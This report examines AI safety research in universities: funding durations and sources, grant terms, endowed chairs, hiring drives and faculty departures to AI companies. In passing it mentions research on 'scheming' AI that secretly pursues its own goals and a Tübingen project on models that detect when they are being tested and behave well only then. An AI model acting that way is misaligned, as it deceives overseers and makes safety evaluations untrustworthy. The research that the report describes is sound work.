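People who hold this view think the professors are sincere but that their work will come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the independent safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he said is "like three years in the rest of the world" at the forefront of AI. Jacob Hilton, the head of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing.

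Training researchers takes even longer. A PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, according to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a post by someone who started one in AI safety in Germany and quit. Leaders of AI companies have said they expect to fully automate AI research by dates including mid-2027 and March 2028, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Even a three-year PhD started in autumn 2026 would end in autumn 2029, after both dates.

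Slow publication is the weakest part of this case. Machine-learning researchers in universities also post their papers online before peer review, so readers do not have to wait for a conference. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that a PhD student can do useful research before finishing and can leave if something better comes up. A commenter on Gleave's post roughly calculated that if a PhD tripled the quality of someone's research, it could be worth doing even if it left only half as much time to work. The research would then have one and a half times the value. The tripling is a guess, but the calculation shows that short timelines alone do not settle whether a PhD is worthwhile.

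*AI x-risk reduction* treats timelines as a main point of disagreement. Its author thought academia starts to look like the clear winner within five to ten years, so only someone confident of very short timelines should prefer industry. Slow hiring is a harder objection to answer, but donors can avoid the delay by funding professors already in post, as they did in Austin and Toronto. The objection therefore applies mainly to new centers and chairs.

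Another complaint, made by a commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, is that the pressure to publish pushes academics toward whatever they can do with current AI systems and away from the central, long-term difficulties. But at least one new center, CoRe Safe AI at Carnegie Mellon, aims to identify safety problems that are not yet visible but that researchers should expect in future systems. The center does conceptual research and has funding from Coefficient Giving. This is only a stated aim, but it suggests that a donor can partly offset the usual academic incentives.

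Computing power is the most concrete obstacle. No university can build an AI system to match those of the leading companies, which have more than a thousand times as much computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. The largest academic computing project in American history will cost $457 million over ten years, and Kothari and colleagues estimate that one large cloud company spends about that much in a few weeks. Academics also cannot inspect the inner workings of the companies' most advanced models.

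Yet *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, in its author's reply to a reader, calls computing power only "a medium-sized deal". Academics can try an idea on a small model and hope that someone with more computers takes it up. They can also build tests, attack models to find weaknesses, or study how a small model works internally. Independent institutes don't train the largest models either, so scarce computing power is mainly an argument for working at a company. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) proposes a shared pool of computing and model access so that researchers need not choose between independence and relevance. Chesterman and Loy similarly recommend that universities form consortia.

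### Do independent programs do more per dollar?

The claim that independent bodies achieve more per dollar is based mostly on training programs. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, runs a remote research program called SPAR and supports student groups. In 2026 it received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, about nine times the five-year grant that launched Berkeley's center. *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* reports that about 80 people took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after going through its programs. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now begin to have an impact within about five to nine months, compared with the one to three years it expected when it started.

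Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving makes the funder's case in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. In 2021 she divided her time between grants for technical safety research and for recruiting and training people. She moved to recruiting and training grants full time partly because she judged them several times more effective, perhaps ten times. She thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved a good deal since.

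None of this compares training programs with universities. Kairos counted its own successes, and the 80 people went through its programs before it had the $50 million. The estimate of five to nine months covers only the strongest participants, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR. Counting jobs also doesn't measure research results. One commenter asked how Kairos would keep its trainees from helping AI companies move faster. Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare training with direct research.

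Dollars may not be the right measure. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money usually sits in an account for another year. If so, donors have a greater shortage of grantmakers than of money, and a university center that requires few grant decisions could be a reasonable use of both.

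The training programs also draw heavily on universities. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks such as AI, or seemed likely to. A quarter of them named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, more than named any other influence. Full-time Stanford students started MATS, a well-known program that pairs new researchers with mentors. Hobbhahn had a master's degree in machine learning and had done part of a PhD when he joined MATS in 2023, and he founded Apollo afterwards. Such programs quickly move people who already have years of university education into safety work.

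This reply is limited because most of the groups in the survey were presumably student clubs, which need a campus but not an AI safety center. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* warns that these clubs easily fall apart without strong organizers. A center on the same campus might keep a club going after its organizers graduate, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Universities also supply critics from outside the close circle of independent safety researchers. Transformer, itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, argues that these researchers gained speed by giving up scrutiny and some public trust. Many of them live, work and socialize together in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and take money from the same few donors. David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that one reason researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in academic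 venues was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Another group of researchers compared recent studies of "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. A university department can help here because it employs experts who have no stake in the conclusion.

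### What each view predicts

The disagreement turns on four questions of fact.

| Question | If universities are building lasting institutions | If much of the growth is branding | If universities are the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the money last? | Universities and new donors take over costs after the first grant | Most spending stops with the first grant, though the name may survive | Donors move their money to institutes and training programs |
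| Do people stay? | Universities fill new permanent posts, and replace anyone who leaves | Existing professors stay, but few new posts appear | The strongest researchers leave for companies and independent institutes |
| Is the research new? | Members take up new problems and train students in them | Members publish much the same work under a new label | The research is new, but comes too late or uses models too small to matter |
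| Do hosts and governments keep their support? | Support survives a change of director or government | Support fades once AI safety is no longer in fashion | Support may continue, but does not make the work fast enough |

Some outcomes would fit more than one view. A professor staying for ten years is weak evidence of a lasting institution if the job existed before the center did, since critics who see the growth as branding would expect that too. It would be much stronger evidence if the university created a new post and filled it again after the first holder left.

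A donor who moves money from a university to a training program has probably lost patience with universities but not with AI safety. If the donor instead leaves the field, universities lose the money that kept the AI safety label attractive, and the critics would expect them to drop it.

Public money is harder to interpret. Chesterman and Loy warn that governments can use research funding to punish universities, citing recent experience in the United States. A center could therefore lose its grant for political reasons, regardless of the quality of its research.

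## How long the money lasts

Most of the known university grants for AI safety since 2023 run for three years or less. Few have ended, so there is little direct evidence of whether donors will renew them. But several of the programs that awarded them have closed or postponed their next round, and some researchers will have to find a different funder even if their work goes well.

### What $10 million pays for

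How long a gift can pay people depends on whether the university invests it as an endowment or spends it all by an agreed date.

A $10 million endowment with a yearly payout of 4 percent provides $400,000 a year indefinitely. A $10 million grant spent evenly over five years provides $2 million a year until it runs out. The endowment takes 25 years to pay out $10 million.

Suppose a professor costs $260,000 a year with benefits, a postdoctoral researcher $100,000, and a PhD student $80,000 including tuition. These are round figures for a well-paying American university. The endowment would then pay for one professor and one postdoctoral researcher, with $40,000 a year left for travel and computing.

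The five-year grant would support a much larger group, but part of it would go to overhead, the university's charge for buildings and administration. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, limits overhead to 10 percent of an award, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). That would leave $1.8 million a year, enough for ten postdoctoral researchers and eight PhD students. American universities often add more than 50 percent to a federal grant's direct costs for overhead. At 50 percent, $1.33 million a year would be left, enough for about a quarter fewer positions.

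The endowment keeps its value only if the investments earn 4 percent above inflation. Otherwise the $400,000 buys less research each year. The group funded for five years would start shrinking well before the money ran out, because a new PhD student needs four or five years of support. It would have to stop admitting students after the first year or so, and its postdoctoral researchers would start looking for other jobs.

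A donor can also choose a length of time in between. If investments earn 4 percent after inflation, $10 million can pay about $736,000 a year for 20 years before it runs out. That is nearly twice the endowment's payout, and 20 years covers much of a professor's career.

The best choice depends partly on when the donor expects the research to matter. A donor who thinks dangerous AI could arrive within five years would rather fund 18 researchers now than two forever, while one who wants a university to be teaching the subject in 2050 would prefer the endowment. A short grant therefore doesn't mean the donor doubts the work, but it leaves the university to decide what happens when the money runs out.

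### Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences

Coefficient Giving's known grants to Austin and Waterloo pay for particular professors' work over two or three years. In December 2024 it recommended $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and field-building at UT Austin, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*. The philosopher Christian Tarsney and the computer scientist Brad Knox lead the work. Both belong to the AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI), whose website lists only one supporter, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's former name).

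The grant comes to $442,500 a year, slightly more than the $10 million endowment would pay. To provide that much permanently at a 4 percent payout, Coefficient Giving would have had to give about $11 million, or 12.5 times the size of the grant.

In November 2025 the university announced an award from Coefficient Giving to AHOI by name. UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* gives no amount or duration and does not call the award a renewal. The award is probably new money, since the announcement came 11 months after the first grant, but the university may have announced the first grant late.

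Scott Aaronson, another member of AHOI, has a separate, larger grant. Good Ventures lists $1,650,000 over three years for research he leads on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. The two Austin grants of known size total about $2.5 million. If Coefficient Giving had endowed that sum, the university would have about $100,000 a year, enough for one postdoctoral researcher.

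In September 2024 Austin's Good Systems program, which studies ethical AI, also announced two postdoctoral fellows to work on research themes alongside Knox's existing theme on alignment. Knox's theme continues, but the university now lists one of the fellows' themes, on AI in the workplace, as past. It gives no reason, though a theme that depends on a temporary fellow is easily lost when the fellow leaves.

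Pascal Poupart, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, received a two-year grant of $412,500 in December 2025 (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). He and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University will study systems that coordinate several AI agents, and train them on examples of safe and unsafe behavior. Their PhD students and a postdoctoral researcher will take part. At the costs assumed above and 10 percent overhead, the grant would cover one postdoctoral researcher and one student. It will end before a student who starts now can finish a PhD.

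Coefficient Giving made similar grants before it changed its name. One gave the UCLA School of Law $1,536,222, mainly so that two professors already on the faculty could hire two fellows for three years and hold meetings on AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*.

Schmidt Sciences offers larger grants, but for even less time. Its 2026 call for proposals offered two sizes of grant, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to $5 million or more, both lasting one to three years. The funder was most interested in the larger projects.

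Schmidt Sciences pays for a large multi-year project through a series of one-year gifts. Each new payment depends on the project's progress, and the later years are "not assured". It also does not guarantee extra time to spend leftover money. If national law or a university's rules require the full salary in advance, as can happen in France, Schmidt Sciences may pay several years at once. Elsewhere, a lab has to offer its postdoctoral researchers one-year contracts or persuade the university to accept the risk that later payments won't come.

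The 10 percent limit on overhead lets more of each gift reach the researchers, but a university that normally charges 50 percent has to cover the difference from other funds. A dean who accepts many such gifts is in effect subsidizing them. This may show real commitment, but the dean could also lose interest once there are too many gifts to subsidize.

Many of Schmidt Sciences' awards are modest. Three computer scientists at Ohio State University share $500,000 for AI safety research, and a fourth has $92,364, according to TDAI, the university's data institute. Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington has a $300,000 award to study whether language models reason toward conclusions they favor, as people often do (Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026)).

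These awards could still add up to a lot of research. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* features nearly fifty projects. It argues that AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have little commercial reason to pay for basic research that benefits everyone. That is a good argument for lasting support, but the money comes a year at a time.

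### Government programs

Britain's Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by the time it announced its first grants in February 2026. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applicants. The £27 million works out to an average of about £450,000 per grant. The recipients were in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

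Five of the seven best-known awards went to university projects, which suggests that universities received a large share, but seven awards are too few to estimate the share of all 60. UK AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range: one at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one at Stanford, and one at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit. Stanford has announced two more, one of them a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Economists at Toulouse and Northwestern lead another (Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026)), and the seventh is at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute.

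The number of applications shows that researchers want to do this work or want the funding, but the terms suit short projects by existing groups. Projects should last 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months if UK AISI alone funds them, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A grant can pay PhD students while they work on the project, but not for a full four-year PhD. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, when the project reports on its milestones, so the university has to advance the salaries. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the grant ends.

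UK AISI expected projects to start about two weeks after the agreement was signed, and one applicant objected that nobody could recruit researchers that fast. UK AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables, but it refuses to pay for training because it expects teams to have the skills they need already. A professor with an established lab can meet these terms much more easily than a new center with posts to fill.

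Some grants last long enough to employ people properly. The grant in Tübingen will pay five researchers full time for two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). They will study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them, since a model that behaves well only during tests would make test results misleading.

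When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer, but by August it had abandoned that plan. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program as unlikely in 2026, although the institute still expects to offer other academic grants. A six-month project that began in February would have ended by August, with no second round to apply to.

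The institute's other grants are smaller. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute chose 20 projects for its first scheme, which was for research on the risks of using AI in power grids, hospitals and financial markets, and then closed it to applications, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

Canada's AI Safety Catalyst Projects have a single government funder, the federal innovation ministry, which pays for them through the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR runs the research program. In one project, researchers from the University of Montreal, York University, Cornell and several organizations outside universities work on misinformation and AI literacy. CIFAR is also putting $1 million into the Alignment Project. If that money is only for the four Canadian projects there and they all draw the maximum, it will last about 18 months.

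The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started earlier than either. In February 2023 it invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program on AI systems that stay safe during extreme events and can detect their own unusual behavior. ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier, so NSF had probably been planning the program before the release. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners, with proposal deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024.

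NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, which ExecutiveGov reported would go to 11 projects, or roughly $1 million each. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* now lists the program as archived. Archiving does not cancel existing grants, but it prevents their holders from applying to the program again.

### Company money

OpenAI's best-known grants to outside safety researchers outlasted the Superalignment team, which they were named after. In December 2023 the company offered $10 million, with support from Eric Schmidt, for research on how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. University labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for one-year fellowships worth $150,000. The Superalignment team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

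Arb Research found no named successor to the team in 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have offered a second round of the grants. OpenAI funded outside research again in 2026, with £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of that project's total, but this was little help to students whose fellowships had already ended.

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropic donors also contributed. In its latest round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Four are universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The rest are mostly nonprofits and companies.

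The Meridian Institute, the fund's first manager, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The latest round used about half of the original sum, so not much can remain. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent problems, and it mentioned no new contributions in its announcement.

Newer company funding is either small or hard to turn into jobs. Mace AI is paying for one doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on AI safety and on making models easier to understand, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. Nvidia's pledge of computing power to British researchers lasts five years, longer than any of the other company programs, but a lab could still have access in 2031 after losing the staff who knew how to use it.

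### Which grants donors have renewed

The table shows some of the grants and fellowships with known or approximate starting dates.

| Recipient | Sum | Length | Ends around | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, first grant | $5.6 million | 5 years | 2021 | $11.4 million for five more years |
| Berkeley's center, second grant | $11.4 million | 5 years | 2026 | Not known |
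| OpenAI's Superalignment fellows | $150,000 each | 1 year | 2025 | No second round known |
| UT Austin, Tarsney and Knox | $885,000 | 2 years | Dec 2026 | Possibly the award of November 2025 |
| Waterloo and Carleton | $412,500 | 2 years | Dec 2027 | Not yet due |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Not given | 2 years | Early 2028 | Not yet due |
| Denmark's Centre for AI in Society | DKK 50.7 million | 3 years | May 2028 | Not yet due |
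| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 awards | Up to $5 million or more | 1 to 3 years | 2027 to 2029 | Schmidt Sciences decides each year |

Berkeley's center is the only one whose funding has clearly been renewed, and it began long before the recent growth. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its support, which suggests that a donor who likes a center's work will keep paying for it. But the second grant's five years also end around 2026, when the center will need another renewal.

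AHOI at Austin, one of the newer groups, received an award in November 2025 that may or may not have been new money. If it was, Coefficient Giving decided to continue its funding before the first grant was half spent. If not, AHOI's main known grant runs out this month.

In both places the later money came from the original donor. People who expect the new centers to last predict that universities and new donors will gradually take over the costs, but none of these grants shows that happening yet. Renewal by the same donor is a better outcome than critics predicted, since they expected most spending to stop with the first grant. But it leaves a center dependent on one organization's opinion of it, and a second grant can increase that dependence if the center grows.

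Research can continue after a grant program closes, even if no single grant is renewed. A professor whose NSF grant ends can apply to Schmidt Sciences, and many probably will. Ohio State's researchers have received over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving on top of their Schmidt awards (TDAI). The staff may change with each new grant, however, and the new funder may want a different project.

### How few funders there are

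There are fewer independent funders than programs. Coefficient Giving and its main backer, Good Ventures, fund the projects in Austin and were NSF's partners. Schmidt Sciences has its own program and contributes to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and Eric Schmidt supported OpenAI's grants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all contributed to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. If Schmidt Sciences stopped funding AI safety, three programs would have less money to give.

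No one seems to have calculated what share of university AI safety money comes from each funder. The closest figure covers technical research on alignment and oversight, both inside and outside universities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of this work and spent about $12 million on it in 2024. Transformer gets most of its own money from Open Philanthropy, so it has reason to know, but also some reason to present its funder as important.

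British public money has made the field less dependent on philanthropists. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is three times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment in 2024. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, also has a £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer. But the £27 million is for a single funding round, and the field could quickly become more dependent on philanthropists again if UK AISI does not hold another.

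Other donors are appearing, mostly for work that is related to AI safety but not central to it. The Hewlett Foundation has given a University of Virginia team $3.4 million to find out whether AI systems' scores on biology tests predict what they can do in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Humanity AI, a group of foundations, plans to spend more than $500 million over five years, and the MacArthur Foundation has announced $10 million in related grants. Their subjects are the arts, work, democracy, education and security, so the money will suit a responsible AI institute better than an alignment group. New York's center, with $55 million from an alumnus and the state, is a rare example of a large safety commitment from outside the field's usual donors.

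Science normally runs on short, competitive grants, even in established fields such as chemistry, so short funding doesn't necessarily mean that AI safety is a passing fashion. In many subjects, American professors pay their students and postdoctoral researchers from grants of three to five years, and spend much of their time applying for the next one. TRAILS, Maryland's institute for trustworthy AI, gives its research teams seed money and expects them to find outside funding or new partners later.

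The reply is right about the length of the grants. It would be unfair to call a lab branding just because its money lasts two years, especially if the professor has a permanent job. Government funders also renew AI research when they think it has gone well. NSF renewed its funding for a general AI institute led by UT Austin with $20 million over five years, according to Austin Journal's *NSF renews $20M grant for UT Austin’s artificial intelligence institute*. That is about nine times as much per year as the grant to Tarsney and Knox, although several universities share it.

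An AI safety researcher whose proposal fails cannot count on being able to apply to the same funder again the next year, as a chemist usually can. NSF's safety program had two deadlines, the Alignment Project has held one round so far, and OpenAI's grants seem to have had only one. For a lab that has to keep its staff together, regular chances to apply probably matter more than an extra year on any one grant. According to TDAI, Coefficient Giving accepts applications year-round in two AI programs, but one is for building the field's workforce and the other is for people changing careers.

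## Professorships and hires, and whether people stay

A professor on a university salary can miss out on a grant and still have a job when the next round opens. Universities have created many such posts in AI since 2023, but few are clearly for AI safety. AI companies are also hiring professors away, including several who work on safety.

### Chairs in AI and chairs in AI safety

Some of the best-funded chairs cover AI as a whole. The University of Toronto's Hinton Chair is funded with $20 million, half of it from Google, and Georgetown University's Bertrand chair with $13.7 million. At a payout of 4 percent, those sums would yield about $800,000 and $550,000 a year, enough for a professor's full salary and a small research group. Oxford's Ashall chair also covers AI as a whole. The holders may work on safety, but the subject of their chairs doesn't require it.

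Gillian Hadfield is Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance at Johns Hopkins University. She came from the University of Toronto, where she was the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Her hiring gave Johns Hopkins a prominent scholar of AI safety but did not add one to universities as a whole, because she already had a professorship and Toronto passed her old chair to two existing faculty members.

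The University of Toronto appointed two AI safety researchers, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, to five-year terms as Schwartz Reisman Chairs in Technology and Society. Both were already associate professors of computer science there, so the chairs created no new faculty positions.

A chair's title matters most when the holder leaves. A university filling a chair in AI alignment will look for someone who works on alignment, or ask the donor to change the terms. Toronto could give its chair in technology and society to an expert on privacy law, who would still fit the title. The chair's subject has already shifted once, since Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist and her successors are computer scientists. That change brought the chair closer to technical safety research, but the next appointment might not continue in that direction.

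Other new chairs overlap only partly with safety. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Cameron Buckner took up an endowed chair in the philosophy of AI at the University of Florida in 2024. The field's central questions include what it means to have a mind and what counts as knowledge. An answer to either could help someone align an AI system, but a philosopher can spend years on both without considering how to prevent harm.

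Nobody seems to keep a list of chairs with safety, alignment or trustworthiness in their titles, so there may be more chairs like Hadfield's than are apparent.

### Hiring drives

Ohio State University plans to add 100 tenure-track professors with expertise in AI over five years to the about 300 scholars there who already work with it. The university's announcement, *Ohio State to hire 100 new faculty with AI expertise*, divides the new professors into three cohorts. One will study the theory and mathematics of AI, another its applications, and the third "Responsible AI and Cybersecurity". The university expected the first group to start in autumn 2026.

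Ohio State's 100 posts are the kind that people who expect lasting institutions hope to see, but it is impossible to say how many will go to safety researchers. The announcement doesn't give the size of any cohort. An equal split would put about 33 people in the third, most of them probably in ethics and ordinary cybersecurity. If a quarter of that cohort worked on AI safety, Ohio State would have eight new safety professors, as many people as Jacob Steinhardt's whole group at Berkeley had in 2022. The theory cohort could include a few more, but the university could also fill all 100 posts without hiring anyone who works on safety.

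The University of Texas at Austin began a similar drive earlier. On January 31, 2024, its president declared "The Year of AI" and announced a recruitment program worth several million dollars, according to *Letter from the Executive Director* (Harris, 2024), which was written to the university's alumni. A tenure-track advertisement from Austin suggests how broadly universities use the term "responsible AI". *Tenure-Track Hiring in Human-Centered & Responsible AI @ UT Austin* (Lease) invited applications from people who work on subjects including accountability, privacy, the reliability of information, "human safety, health, and wellbeing", and energy-efficient computing, so both alignment researchers and experts on the electricity use of data centers could apply.

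Palmer found that more than a dozen philosophy departments had advertised tenure-track posts focused on AI by mid-October 2026, including those at Purdue, Georgia Tech and the University of Illinois at Chicago. Joshua Thurow, who chairs the philosophy and classics department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, said he had never seen one area dominate the job market like this. He said that many departments struggle to get any hire approved and look for something their administrators will like, and that "AI is the thing that every university is excited about right now".

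Thurow's explanation sounds like the critics' account of branding, except that these are new posts. A philosopher hired in 2027 because AI is fashionable may still be teaching at the same university in 2055. But if that person leaves after the fashion has passed, the dean may give the salary to a different subject.

Some safety researchers also have job titles that don't mention safety. Tim Rudner is an assistant professor of statistical sciences at Toronto and has a research fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge. His Trinity profile, *Tim G. J. Rudner*, lists his interests as machine learning, AI safety and AI governance, including the regulation of the most advanced models. A count of posts with "safety" in the title would miss him, while a count of everyone hired in responsible AI would include many people who don't work on safety. The only reliable method is to read what each new professor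 publishes, but most of the people in the 2026 drives have barely started.

### How often AI researchers leave universities

The best evidence on departures covers AI researchers in general. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. It linked their publications to Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings. Earlier studies had mostly relied on publications, which made people hard to follow once they joined a company and stopped publishing.

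The researchers counted someone as an AI researcher if the field they published in most was AI or a closely related one, such as machine learning or computer vision. The share of these people working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent by 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 percent at the start of the 2010s to 3.4 percent in the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021.

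The study's academics include PhD students with a published paper, many of whom leave because they have graduated, so the rate for assistant professors is probably a good deal lower than 6.6 percent a year. If 6.6 percent of a group did leave each year, about a third would be gone within six years, roughly the time it takes to get tenure. That would be a serious loss for any center that relied on young professors.

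Pay is a major factor in whether researchers stay at universities. The best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Pay for the best-paid 1 percent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period. Average academic pay in the field fell after inflation, though Akcigit and colleagues attribute this partly to a growing number of students and part-time teachers in the data.

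To find out how moving to industry affects someone's research, the study compared people who left universities for companies with people who moved between universities. People who change jobs tend to differ from those who stay, so comparing two groups of movers is fairer than comparing movers with everyone else. The study also matched people by age, field and year, and followed each person from three years before the move to three years after.

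Three years after joining a company, researchers published about 65 percent fewer papers a year than those who had changed universities. They were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. They obtained more than six times as many patents and earned 63 percent more. The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved, which makes it less likely that the people who chose industry were already losing interest in publishing.

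These results need care when applied to AI safety because the data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before most of the safety teams at AI companies reached their present size. Those teams release much of their research as blog posts and technical reports, which a count of papers probably misses. A safety professor who joins Anthropic may therefore contribute more to public knowledge than the 65 percent figure implies. But a company can withhold results, and the professor's university loses a supervisor whether or not the company publishes.

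A second study suggests that successful young researchers are especially likely to leave for industry. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Those who moved published less, and by the study's estimate this means about 1,000 fewer public AI papers and 2,000 fewer public papers in other areas of computer science each year.

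A new center needs good papers to win its next grant, and those papers also make its staff more visible to companies. But having a paper accepted also made female students and postdoctoral researchers more likely to get a tenure-track job, while the pull toward top firms was stronger for men.

### The departures of 2026

In 2026 The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors who had left or taken leave for AI companies. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that 211 AI faculty left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, an average of 14 a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 62 left to found startups. Because the two counts are based on different definitions, comparing them can't establish how much faster professors are leaving now, but people inside the universities believe the pace has increased.

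Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that departures of professors to AI companies had risen sharply in 2026, according to Zhang (张) in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. In July alone, Meta hired Sanmi Koyejo from Stanford and Bo Li from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Both have worked on trustworthy AI, so their departures affect the safety field directly. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March on sabbatical.

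Companies attract professors with computing power as well as pay, and higher university salaries would not solve the lack of equipment at universities. Gonzalez said that anyone who had used a company's machines would find it very hard to return to a university and supervise graduate students with little equipment.

AI companies also recruit faculty from outside computer science. At Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones are both away this year, and the dean has said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* mentions that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is on leave from Duke.

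Philosophers who study AI are leaving universities while departments advertise for more of them. Buckner told Palmer that half of his friends in the field had already gone to large technology companies, which offered them a lot of money and put them in charge of research. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, and readers added others. One of the four at Anthropic, Ben Levinstein, was an associate professor at Illinois. He went to Anthropic on leave and then decided to stay, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

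Some academics have chosen not to work at AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and coauthor Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas, where the two work. Frazier and Chandar warn that knowledge of AI is concentrating in what they call the "Silicon Tower", whose researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can see. They think society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

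### A new group in Austin loses a leader, at least in part

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, announced in summer 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". "Character" presumably means the values and manner Anthropic tries to give its model, Claude. According to UT Austin, Lederman was one of three co-leaders of the university's AI+Human Objectives Initiative when it announced its grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

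He may not have left the group entirely, since UT Austin still listed him as a member in July 2026. It is unclear whether he remains a co-leader. Daily Nous reports that he had been on leave from Texas and teaching at New York University, and planned to keep doing so. He may therefore have spent little time on the initiative even before Anthropic hired him.

The other two leaders are Brad Knox, a research associate professor, and Kyle Mahowald, who was an assistant professor of linguistics at the time of the grant. American universities usually pay research professors from grants and do not offer them tenure, and assistant professors have not yet earned it. So Lederman, the one who joined a company, probably had the most secure job of the three.

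The group still has ten other members and could find a new co-leader among them. If it does, it will have survived its first loss of a leader, unlike Samuel Bowman's group at New York University.

### Toronto's two chairs

Grosse and Duvenaud were both working at Anthropic when Toronto gave them their chairs in mid-2024, and the university's announcement mentioned those jobs alongside their academic posts. The five-year terms should run until mid-2029. David Lie, the new director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, said one of his main priorities was to make Toronto the leading place in Canada, and perhaps the world, for discussion and research on AI safety.

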